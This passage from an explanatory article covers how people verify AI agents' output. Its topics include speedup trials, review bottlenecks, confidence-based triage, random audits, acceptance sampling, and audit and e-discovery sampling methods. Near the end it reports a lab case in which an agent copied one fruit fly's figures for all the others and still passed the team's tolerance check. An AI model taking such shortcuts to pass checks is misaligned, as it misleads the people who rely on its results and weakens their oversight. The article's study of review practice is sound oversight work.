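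Some of the assumptions put the model at a disadvantage. Work that loses to an expert's may still be usable, or need only a small correction. Experts' own work often needs a review too, and the calculation leaves out the cost of that review. Other assumptions favor the model. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad deliverable and, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

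Lijo replaces the assumption about full redos with a range. GPT-5 makes the work 3.6 times faster if a failed draft takes no time to fix, and 1.12 times faster if it needs a complete redo. The true figure for this workflow lies between the two.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models do better work. If graders preferred a model's deliverable 80% of the time, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.1. Even a perfect, instant model couldn't give a speedup above 3.7 if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. A larger speedup would require faster reviews or leaving some results unreviewed.

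### Developers timed with and without AI

The research organisation METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI saves time in real work. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 19% longer when they could use it. They also misjudged its effect on their speed by roughly 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

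Lijo reanalysed the data and found a 24% slowdown when measured in total hours rather than as the effect on a typical task. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so the trial can't show how often AI helped. AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

That trial used tools that are now badly out of date. METR began another in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they are probably the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time properly for people running several agents at once. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed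 the data and found a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out the developers who refused to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to reduce the running time of a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so the advantage over working without AI is probably larger. But running time is easy to measure, so participants could quickly see whether a change had worked. A better model may save less time when someone has to read the result to judge it.

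No trial seems to have both compared current agents with unaided work and counted the errors left at the end. Estimates of how long a person would need to reproduce an agent's output can't replace such a trial. Epoch AI treats its estimate for OpenAI's coding agent as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

### More output for the same reviewers

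The calculations so far assume that reviewers have time for all the checking worth doing. They no longer do when agents produce more work and the number of reviewers stays the same.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events to compare 718 software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but the companies' output rose by less. With coding agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

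A formula from Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives the share of outputs that get checked. Let $a$ be the share of checking that software can do without people, $B$ the reviewers' available hours, $h$ the hours a person needs per output, and $N$ the number of outputs. When people can't keep up, the checked share is

$$a + (1-a)\,\frac{B}{hN}.$$

In Gan's example, software does 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%.

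The change looks worse when counted in invoices. If the bookkeeper's agent goes from 1,000 to 2,000 invoices a month, the number left unchecked rises from 400 to 1,200. If 5% of those are wrong, the number of errors in unchecked invoices triples from 20 to 60. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about 1.7% to keep that number at 20.

The formula doesn't include which outputs people choose to check or how well they check them. Choosing well could reduce the damage a lot. Gan's figures show that the share of work checked can hold steady while the checks become less thorough. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021 even as submissions grew, but reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. The figures don't prove that AI caused this.

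More capable agents may not remove the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that a better agent reduces the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting each unit of work, but that the total still grows in proportion to the size of the job. This result follows largely from the paper's assumptions. Tests or formal proofs can take over much of the checking, but somebody still has to specify whatever the agent can't infer, so on unfamiliar work the total effort still grows with the size of the job. Gan's formula covers only the checking, so if software can do all of it, $a$ equals one and the checked share stays at 100% however much the agents produce.

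### Time spent supervising agents

According to Anthropic's report on its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Employees responded with "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents.

Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These figures leave out meetings and everything else people do without Claude, so some coverage, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), was wrong to report 22% of employees' time. Meta-work also covers more than checking. *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026) lists managing other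 agents and writing standing instructions, as well as building monitors and checking output. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how much time employees spend on review, though the increase does show that looking after agents takes up a growing part of their work with Claude.

The report's estimate of reading time is more useful for judging whether people could check everything. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the hours one employee would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words per minute. The last column compares those hours with a 40-hour week spent only on reading.

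| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

Engineers could read at most a tenth of what their agents write, and checking takes more than reading. Much of this text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so engineers may be able to review a far larger share of the finished results. But a company whose agents write this much could not follow a rule that a person must read everything.

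The report also found that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, but this figure needs more caution. Neely notes that it counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck, and a person who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of it. Hochstein adds that the report doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Anthropic sells the agents it describes and was preparing to go public, and researchers quoted in the press questioned its motives for publishing. Its staff are also among the heaviest users of agents. The report found that the same employees produced more after adopting new tools, so the extra supervision may well be worthwhile. But it measures output by counts such as code written and contracts processed, and doesn't subtract the harm done by errors.

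### Why firms skip checks that would pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to deploy more and more unverified work (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026). The cost of producing work with AI keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and expertise, which are hard to expand. A company that waits for verification falls behind competitors that don't. A company that skips it keeps the gains from moving fast, but customers, suppliers or the public bear part of the loss when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues describe the result as hidden debt, because measured output rises while the errors in it cause losses later.

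In an example using Lijo's model, an agent is wrong 5% of the time and each error loses 600 minutes, only 60 of them the company's. Counting only its own losses, the company should check if the error rate is above 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, so it doesn't check. Compared with checking for 8.9 minutes, the best checking time, not checking saves the company about 7 minutes per task and loses everyone else about 22. Making the company bear more of the damage would change its decision, but giving it better information about the agent wouldn't.

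The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure how much hidden debt exists. Companies also have reasons to avoid this debt, because a supplier who keeps receiving wrong payments may demand stricter terms. The risk seems greatest where errors surface late or nobody can trace them to the company that made them.

### When unchecked work is worth having

Plenty of work doesn't need checking. If an escaped error takes 15 minutes to deal with, while finding one still takes 5 minutes and repairing it takes 10, the threshold is 5 / (15 − 10), or 100%. Checking such work would never save time, however often the agent made mistakes. If the agent were useless, the remedy would be to stop using it.

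Errors do little harm when people see them quickly and can undo them. Booking the wrong meeting room inconveniences a few colleagues for five minutes. A script that sorts holiday photos can run on a copy, which leaves the originals intact. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products produced output that people could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Users check such output as they use it, with almost no extra effort.

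A company can also make errors easier to correct. If payments wait in a draft batch until Friday, someone who notices a double payment before then can just delete the line.

Skipping review can make sense even for expensive professional work. Experts judged about 29% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval to be bad or catastrophic, so at most 18% of all its deliverables were unusable. Reviewing a deliverable takes 109 minutes, and redoing it takes 404. Even if reviewers caught every unusable deliverable, reviewing everything would be worthwhile only if letting one through did, on average, more than about 17 hours' worth of damage. Many internal reports would do less damage than that.

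But the average can hide the errors that matter most. About one in ten of those unusable deliverables was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If each of the others wastes eight hours, reviewing everything is worth the time once a catastrophic one wastes about 95 hours, and a lawsuit easily takes more. A team that estimates its losses from the errors it has seen may underestimate them if none was catastrophic.

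## Choosing which outputs to check, and how many

When an agent produces more than its reviewers can check, somebody has to decide which outputs they open. It is safer to start with what an error would do than to take the first outputs, the odd-looking ones or the largest. A bookkeeper who receives 2,000 invoices a week and has time for 350 can check every invoice where a mistake would be serious, use warning signs to pick some of the others, and then check a random sample of what is left.

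### Sorting outputs by what an error would do

Errors differ in how much harm they do, whether they can be undone, and whether anyone would notice them without a check. A supplier who is underpaid usually complains, but one who is paid twice may say nothing, so a company that waits for complaints will hear mostly about underpayments.

| Output | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Would the error show by itself? | Sensible check |
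|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to changed bank details | The whole payment | Seldom | Only when the real supplier asks for the money | Every one, before payment |
| Invoice for €40,000 | Large | Usually, but slowly | Perhaps not, if the company overpays | Every one, before payment |
| Ordinary invoice from a regular supplier | Small | Usually | Perhaps not, if the company overpays | Those with warning signs, plus a random sample |
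| Email asking for a missing order number | Very small | No | Yes, when the supplier replies | A few, or none |

No single column is enough to decide what to check. Nobody can unsend the email, but a mistaken one does so little harm that it hardly needs checking. Small errors can also add up. A €5 mistake on every invoice costs this company €10,000 a week.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests further grounds for sending a case to a person, including how new the situation is, how good the evidence is, and whether automatic monitors disagree about it. Jarmak advises against combining these into one unexplained risk score. A reviewer who sees "new bank details" knows what to check, unlike one who sees only "risk: 0.8".

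An agent's good record with one kind of action is also weak evidence that it will handle another kind well. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean restarts of a service don't show that the agent can safely replace the passwords and keys other systems rely on. A bookkeeper who has seen the agent match thousands of invoices correctly has no reason to let it edit suppliers' bank details unchecked.

### Using the agent's confidence

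Most outputs fall between the dangerous and the trivial. A team can triage these by checking the ones that show some sign of being wrong, and the easiest sign to obtain is the agent's stated confidence. The reviewer sets a confidence threshold, checks everything below it and accepts the rest. How much work this saves depends on the review burden, the share of outputs a person must inspect to keep the errors that get past review below a chosen limit.

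In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the review burden for six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. Four AI models did every task three times under each of three set-ups. The first only asked for the answers. The second also required a cited passage and a confidence level for each answer, and told the model to decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. The third added a self-check, in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it.

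Ahuja allowed at most 1% of answers to remain wrong after review. Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases and then applied it to the other half, much as a company would calibrate on a pilot before starting new work.

| Set-up | Answers right before review | Review burden | Model and task combinations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
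| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

With the plain set-up, a reviewer has no way to choose which outputs to check and must check them all. Asking for citations and confidence halved the reviewer's burden without making the answers more accurate, but three of the 20 combinations then exceeded the error limit. Ahuja writes that only the self-check exceeded it, which contradicts the paper's own counts. Asking for citations and confidence succeeded in 17 combinations and the self-check in 16, too small a difference to show which is safer. The self-check also took nearly twice as long.

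The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they look at, which is why the plain set-up has a perfect score even though about 3.8% of its answers were wrong. If reviewers caught only half of those errors, as people did in several of the experiments described earlier, about 1.9% of the answers would still be wrong after reviewers had checked everything.

The models' confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. In the set-up with citations, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For summaries of real company filings, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing. Using confidence to choose which outputs to check may therefore work for one task and fail for another, even with the same model.

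These results come from a single independent author and cover six tasks and four models. A script generated the documents for four of the tasks, and they were cleaner than real paperwork. One answer key was also wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed that the result looked implausible. The 49% suggests that a confidence signal can save a lot of checking, but each team will have to measure its own figure.

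### Why a threshold chosen with hindsight looks too good

Suppose 100 invoices include five wrong ones, and the agent's confidence in those five was 52%, 60%, 71%, 80% and 84%. Someone who already knows this can catch all five by having a reviewer check every invoice below 85%. But that threshold is based on this batch alone. The next batch may contain a wrong invoice at 93%, which the reviewer would not open.

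A threshold chosen this way reflects chance features of the batch as well as the agent's usual behaviour, so testing it on the same batch makes it look better than it is. In Ahuja's data, the plain set-up's burden was 100% without hindsight and 37.5% with it, but a reviewer would have had no way of knowing which 37.5% to open. With citations and confidence, the burden was 49% without hindsight and 40% with it.

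Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran a larger test. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They chose each agent's confidence threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. When they picked thresholds that just met the reliability target in the first half, only 46% met it in the second. When they aimed five percentage points above the target in the first half, 95% met the original target in the second.

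Hindsight explains only part of that gap. A threshold passed only if its results showed with 95% confidence that it met the target, so one exactly on target would usually fail. A safety margin is useful for both reasons.

Chatrath and colleagues also found that two almost equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To bring the final answers to a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no confidence threshold worked unless people reviewed every case.

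A 76% target still lets nearly one answer in four be wrong. The calculation also assumes that people get 90% of the cases they review right, which nobody measured. The physicians in the dermatology experiment were right 82.6% of the time with AI help. At that accuracy, the plan for Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, since it needs reviewers to be right about 68% of the time. GPT-5.4's plan needs 80.5%, so it would only just meet the target.

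Disagreement between agents can also be a warning sign. *EviSearch*, a system for copying results from clinical trial reports into tables, sends a person some of the cells on which two agents disagree. *EviSearch* (2026) reports that these were 15.6% of all cells and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells at random. The random figure is for a reviewer who corrects every error in those cells, so real gains would be smaller with either method.

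A review queue has to stay small enough for people to read properly. As Jarmak points out, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases produces one false alarm per 100 cases, but 10,000 per million. If real errors are rare, most of the queue will be false alarms.

Triage also misses errors that an agent makes with high confidence and errors that two agents both make. Reviewers have to check outputs that raised no warning to learn how many of these there are.

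### Random audits and the rule of three

A random audit is a thorough check of randomly chosen outputs to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If an auditor checks 300 random invoices and finds no errors, the agent's error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. The auditor needs to work out how high the rate could plausibly be.

If a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, each random output is right with probability $1-p$, and a sample of $n$ is entirely right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A common convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

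$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 audits find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors 4.9% of the time.

This limit assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor with a catch rate of $c$ flags only a share $cp$ of outputs, so the limit rises to $3/(cn)$. At a catch rate of 60%, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. A team therefore needs to know its auditor's catch rate, which it can measure by planting known errors.

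| Clean audits | Error rate is below, if the auditor catches every error | Error rate is below, if the auditor catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

Establishing that an error rate is low takes a lot of time. At four minutes per invoice, 300 audits take 20 hours, and the 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1% take 200 hours. The total number of outputs hardly matters, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for 20,000 invoices as for two million.

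If the audit finds errors, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$ for one error and $6.3/n$ for two, so with two errors in 300 the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps drawing invoices until the limit falls below 1% will sometimes get there by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The estimate can show whether routine checking is worth the time, which it isn't below a certain error rate (4.5% in Lijo's test on an AI reviewer). But an audit that measures the error rate catches only the errors in its sample. If 1% of 20,000 invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of the 200 wrong ones, and the other 197 will still go out.

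### Passing or stopping a whole batch

An inspector can also check a few items from each batch before anyone uses it, and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method, called acceptance sampling, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s, and the US military used it for bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, explains that the military couldn't test every bullet because none would be left to ship, but that skipping the tests altogether could be disastrous in battle.

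A simple rule for invoices is to check 50 at random and pass the batch only if all 50 are right. If a fraction $p$ of the invoices are wrong and the inspector catches every error, the batch passes with probability $(1-p)^{50}$.

| Error rate in the batch | Chance of passing, if the inspector catches every error | Chance of passing, if the inspector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 97% |
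| 1% | 61% | 74% |
| 2% | 36% | 55% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

This rule stops terrible batches but often fails to separate good ones from mediocre ones. A batch with a 1% error rate fails 39% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate still passes more than a third of the time. A clean sample of 50 therefore doesn't show that a batch is good. NIST likewise says the main purpose of such sampling is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality.

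A larger sample with some tolerance for errors separates good batches from bad ones better. If the inspector checks 150 invoices and passes the batch when they find no more than three errors, 94% of batches pass at a 1% error rate and only 5% pass at a 5% error rate. The extra 100 checks take nearly seven hours but avoid many unnecessary full reviews.

How the company handles rejected batches matters as much as the sample. Suppose it passes a batch only if reviewers find no errors in a sample of 50 invoices, and otherwise checks and corrects every invoice in the batch. With perfect checking, the average share of wrong invoices that get through never exceeds about 0.7%, however bad the agent is, because reviewers stop and correct nearly all the batches from an agent that makes many errors. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, this protection mostly disappears. When the agent is wrong 5%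 of the time, more bad batches pass, the full reviews miss 40% of the errors, and about 2.7% of invoices are still wrong at the end.

In a 1942 statement that NIST quotes, Dodge described inspecting more where a characteristic is important and less where earlier inspections have shown good quality. A team could likewise reduce its weekly sample after months of good results and increase it again after a bad week.

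### How financial auditors sample

Financial auditors have long had to judge records they can't check in full. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules, and its standard *AS 2315* covers sampling. An auditor first decides how much error an account could contain without making the financial statements misleading, which the standard calls the tolerable misstatement. Any item that could by itself contain more error than this is a candidate for individual examination, separate from the sample.

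The auditor can sort the remaining items into similar groups, for example by value, and sample from each. The auditor then scales up the errors found in the sample. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor adds any errors from the items checked in full and compares the total with the tolerable amount. If the total is only slightly below that amount, the true figure may well be above it.

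People who audit an agent often skip this step. They find two wrong invoices in a sample, correct both, and treat the problem as solved. If the sample was a twentieth of the batch, there are probably about 38 more wrong invoices in the rest.

The PCAOB separates the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that the auditor looks at an item and misses an error in it. A larger sample reduces only the first risk. An auditor who doesn't know that a tax rate changed in July will miss the resulting errors whether they check 50 invoices or 5,000.

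### How lawyers test automated sorting

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over those relevant to the case. Software does much of the sorting, and the other side wants to know how many relevant documents the software missed. The usual check, called an elusion test, counts the relevant documents in a random sample of the discarded ones.

A very large pile with a low error rate can still contain most of the errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software picks out 100,000 documents and discards 900,000, and 5% of the discarded ones turn out to be relevant. That 5% is 45,000 documents, so the search found only 55,000 of the 100,000 relevant ones. An invoice agent's "no problem" pile needs the same calculation.

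Measuring what share of the relevant documents a review finds takes a larger sample than many people expect. Lawyers often cite about 385 documents as enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that all 385 must be relevant documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, a simple random sample would need about 19,000 documents to include that many. A team measuring what share of an agent's errors its triage catches has the same problem, because few outputs are wrong. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, although needing a larger sample makes such software harder to validate.

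An elusion test also misses mistakes that people made before the documents reached the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows this with an invented case of five million documents:

| What happened to the documents | Number | Relevant in a sample | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
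| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed them | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the unreviewed documents assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, and will estimate that the reviewers found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the reviewers found 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

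A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a real collection. According to ACEDS, a sample from the discard pile suggested that a conventional process, in which software ranks documents and people mark them, had found 100% of the relevant ones. The figure fell to 64% when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had sorted it. Reviewers had marked some relevant documents as irrelevant, and the first test missed these because they never entered the discard pile. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection of 45,004.

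The ACEDS article's author has advised plaintiffs, who gain from stricter tests. But judges in two large US cases, about Uber and insulin prices, also refused to accept a sample of the discard pile alone and required samples from the reviewed documents too. A company that audits only the invoices nobody reviewed is using the method those judges rejected. It should also have someone other than its bookkeeper check some of the invoices the bookkeeper approved.

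### A week with 2,000 invoices

Suppose the bookkeeper's company receives 2,000 invoices a week and pays them on Friday. Forty of them are for large amounts or go to new or changed bank details, and these 40 average €40,000. The other 1,960 are ordinary invoices averaging €500, and the company wants at most 1% of them to be wrong. The 40 make up 2% of the invoices but about 62% of the money. Checking an invoice takes four minutes.

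| Group | Invoices | Checked | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large amount or new bank details | 40 | All 40 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary, with low confidence or a mismatch | 160 | All 160 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary, with no warning sign | 1,800 | 150 at random | 10.0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 350 | 23.3 |

Checking all 2,000 invoices would take 133 hours. If the company used its 350 checks on a random sample, a wrong €40,000 invoice would have an 82.5% chance of going unchecked. If the large invoices are in their own group, someone checks every one.

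On Thursday the company uses the 150 random invoices to decide whether the batch can go to the bank, and stops it if more than three are wrong. Over several weeks, it also uses these checks to estimate the agent's error rate. Suppose it finds one error in 600 checks over the first four weeks. The best estimate of the error rate among invoices without warning signs is then 0.17%, and the upper limit is 4.7/600, or about 0.8%. That is within the company's limit, but up to 14 wrong invoices could still be going out every week, and checking the sample won't catch most of them.

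If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, the upper limit rises to 1.3%, and the company can no longer be confident that it meets its own standard.

The company also has to keep its groups separate when it works out an overall error rate. Suppose that in one week 24 of the 160 invoices with warning signs are wrong, along with one of the 150 random ones. Dividing 25 by 310 gives an error rate of 8%, which is far too high because the bookkeeper checked all the suspicious invoices but only a sample of the rest. One error in the random sample corresponds to about 12 among the 1,800 invoices without warning signs. Adding the 24 gives about 36 wrong out of 1,960 ordinary invoices, or 1.8% before any corrections.

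In the fifth week, the agent's developer releases a new model version, and four of the 150 random invoices are wrong. The company stops the batch. The bookkeeper doesn't have the 110 hours it would take to check the other 1,650, so it makes sense to look at the four errors first. If all four come from one supplier and use last year's tax rate, the bookkeeper can pull out and correct every invoice from that supplier. A fresh random sample of the others then shows whether the problem is limited to that supplier. If the four errors have nothing in common, the company needs to check the whole batch or run it again with the old version.

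### What breaks the arithmetic

An agent that misreads a setting at the start of a run can repeat the mistake in every invoice it handles. An auditor can still estimate the error rate for one week's invoices by sampling at random from the whole week, but a sample that takes many invoices from a few runs is unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 30 invoices from each of ten runs and finds no errors. If each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the 300 clean invoices amount to only ten independent observations, and the true share of bad runs could be as high as 26%. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues keep repeated attempts at a task together in their calculations and treat related cases, such as several from one patient, as a group.

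Because an agent can repeat the same mistake across many outputs, its past accuracy is also a poor guide to next week's. Even after four weeks without errors, a tax change could make the agent get 300 invoices wrong at once.

The company has to start its count of audits again when the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools or the kind of invoices it receives change, because the earlier audits were of a different agent. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish these changes from a change in the company's own standards. If the company tightens its limit from 1% to 0.5%, it can reuse the old audit results and recalculate.

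An estimate from a sample picked by convenience can be wrong by any amount, and no formula can correct it. An auditor who takes the first 150 invoices on Monday may never see any from suppliers who bill on Thursdays. One who skips invoices with missing delivery notes leaves out the cases most likely to be wrong. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should consider whether their conclusion would change if all the items they couldn't examine were misstated. If it would, they should look for other evidence.

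The errors an auditor can find also depend on which list the sample comes from. A sample of ledger entries can't reveal an invoice that the agent never entered, so the auditor also has to start from the mailbox or the delivery notes and check whether each invoice or delivery appears in the ledger.

When errors are rare and serious, there may never be enough cases to show that an agent is reliable. To show that the agent gets fewer than 0.1% of the large invoices wrong, the company would need about 3,000 checks without finding an error, which would take 75 weeks at 40 a week. The model will probably have changed long before then. Jarmak concludes that in such a case an agent's local record can't justify giving it more freedom, even if every result has been clean, so the company should keep checking all 40 large invoices each week.

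## Carrying out a single review

A reviewer needs a procedure that doesn't depend on whether the output looks suspicious. Each of the eight steps below targets errors that a quick read tends to miss. No experiment seems to have tested all eight together. For an ordinary invoice, a quick version of most of them is enough.

1. Write the acceptance criteria before seeing the result, so that the agent's answer doesn't become the standard. For an invoice, the criteria might be that the price is within 1% of the purchase order, the quantity matches the delivery note, the tax rate was in force on the invoice date, and no earlier entry has the same invoice number. The bookkeeper can write this list once and use it for every ordinary invoice.
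2. Estimate the answer where that is cheap. Ten boxes at about €50 each should cost about €500 before tax, so an entry of €5,000 stands out. Without an estimate, the reviewer's only starting point is the agent's figure. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a paper on code review, names anchoring and confirmation bias among the things that can distort reviewers' judgement. A rough estimate won't catch a 2% error, though.
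3. Open the sources. The agent's note that it confirmed the quantity is weaker evidence than the delivery note. The reviewer should open the original in the mailbox, because the agent may have read or saved the wrong file.
4. Recompute a figure of the reviewer's own choosing. A supplier's total for the month is a good choice, because a mistake in any of the entries behind it will probably change it. One match doesn't prove that the other figures are right.
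5. Look for what is missing. If the mailbox contains 200 invoices and the ledger 197, three are missing, and rereading the 197 would never reveal it.
6. List the assumptions the agent made. Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that start work without inferring the user's unstated constraints and then guess wrong. The reviewer should check any assumption that would change the result if it were false, such as the youth price in the aquarium task. The agent can draft the list, but a list is only a starting point. The display that showed reviewers a web agent's requirements and assumptions didn't help them recognise more wrong answers.
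7. Record what was checked and what wasn't. From a note like "opened the delivery note, recomputed the total, skipped the tax code", a colleague can see where an error might remain. Writing it also makes it harder for reviewers to believe that they checked everything.
8. Approve the exact version that will be used. If the agent tidies up a report after the approval, nobody has reviewed the report that goes out, and at least one court has received the wrong version of a filing. The approval should include a version number or a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

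A reviewer who finds an error should work out which step produced it before correcting it. For example, if the agent took an invoice's tax rate from an old table, every other invoice that used the table needs the same correction.

### One fly in place of the group

The computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed is a good test of these steps because its researchers check agents' work for a living. They turn pieces of ordinary lab work into repeatable tasks and compare how agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform on them. They examine the results, traces and logs after the agents finish, rather than watching them work.

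In the fruit fly task described earlier, the agent used one fly's figures for all the others, and the result still fell within a tolerance the team had set in advance.

The team had an acceptance criterion, but it covered only the final figures. An independent estimate or a recomputed group average wouldn't have helped, since both would have matched the agent's figure. Recomputing the average for one of the other flies would have exposed the shortcut, because the agent had copied that fly's speed from another. A reviewer could also have checked how much the flies' speeds differed, since copied speeds lack the variation found among real flies.

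The agent was lucky to pass. Suppose five flies average 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, so the group average is 10. If the tolerance is 10%, an agent that picks one fly passes only if it picks the middle one. If it picks the slowest, its answer is 40% too low. The same shortcut would therefore fail on most recordings, and a lab that had accepted it would find out only if it also knew the right answers for those recordings.

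### A quick plot and an error it can miss

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, began with a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in checking the labels.

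This takes a few seconds and can catch several kinds of mistake, such as plotting the wrong part of the body. It works because Ryo knows from watching flies what the plot should look like, so the agent's explanation can't influence the standard Ryo checks it against.

However, the alternating lines don't help much in checking the later steps. The agent still has to turn positions into speeds and smooth them, because the raw signal is so jagged that the labels would otherwise flicker between stance and swing. It then counts the leg as moving above 20 millimetres per second and as on the ground below that. It also has to leave out periods when the fly is grooming or standing still, which it does with a second file that records when the fly is walking.

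A cutoff is easier for Ryo to check than a trained classifier, because he can see it as a line on the graph and judge whether it makes sense. He doesn't insist on a cutoff, and a classifier could be just as valid. With either method, he has to know that the agent applied it to the right signal and video frames.

Frame numbers can be wrong in a way that is very hard to see. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one, so every label can shift by one frame if an agent moves data between them without adjusting. Ryo said this sometimes happens. The code runs without errors, the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible.

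Suppose a leg alternates between ten frames on the ground and ten in the air. Shifting the labels by one frame makes one label in ten wrong, but the leg still appears to spend half its time in the air. A summary figure can't show the error, and someone looking at hundreds of frames on one graph probably won't notice it either.

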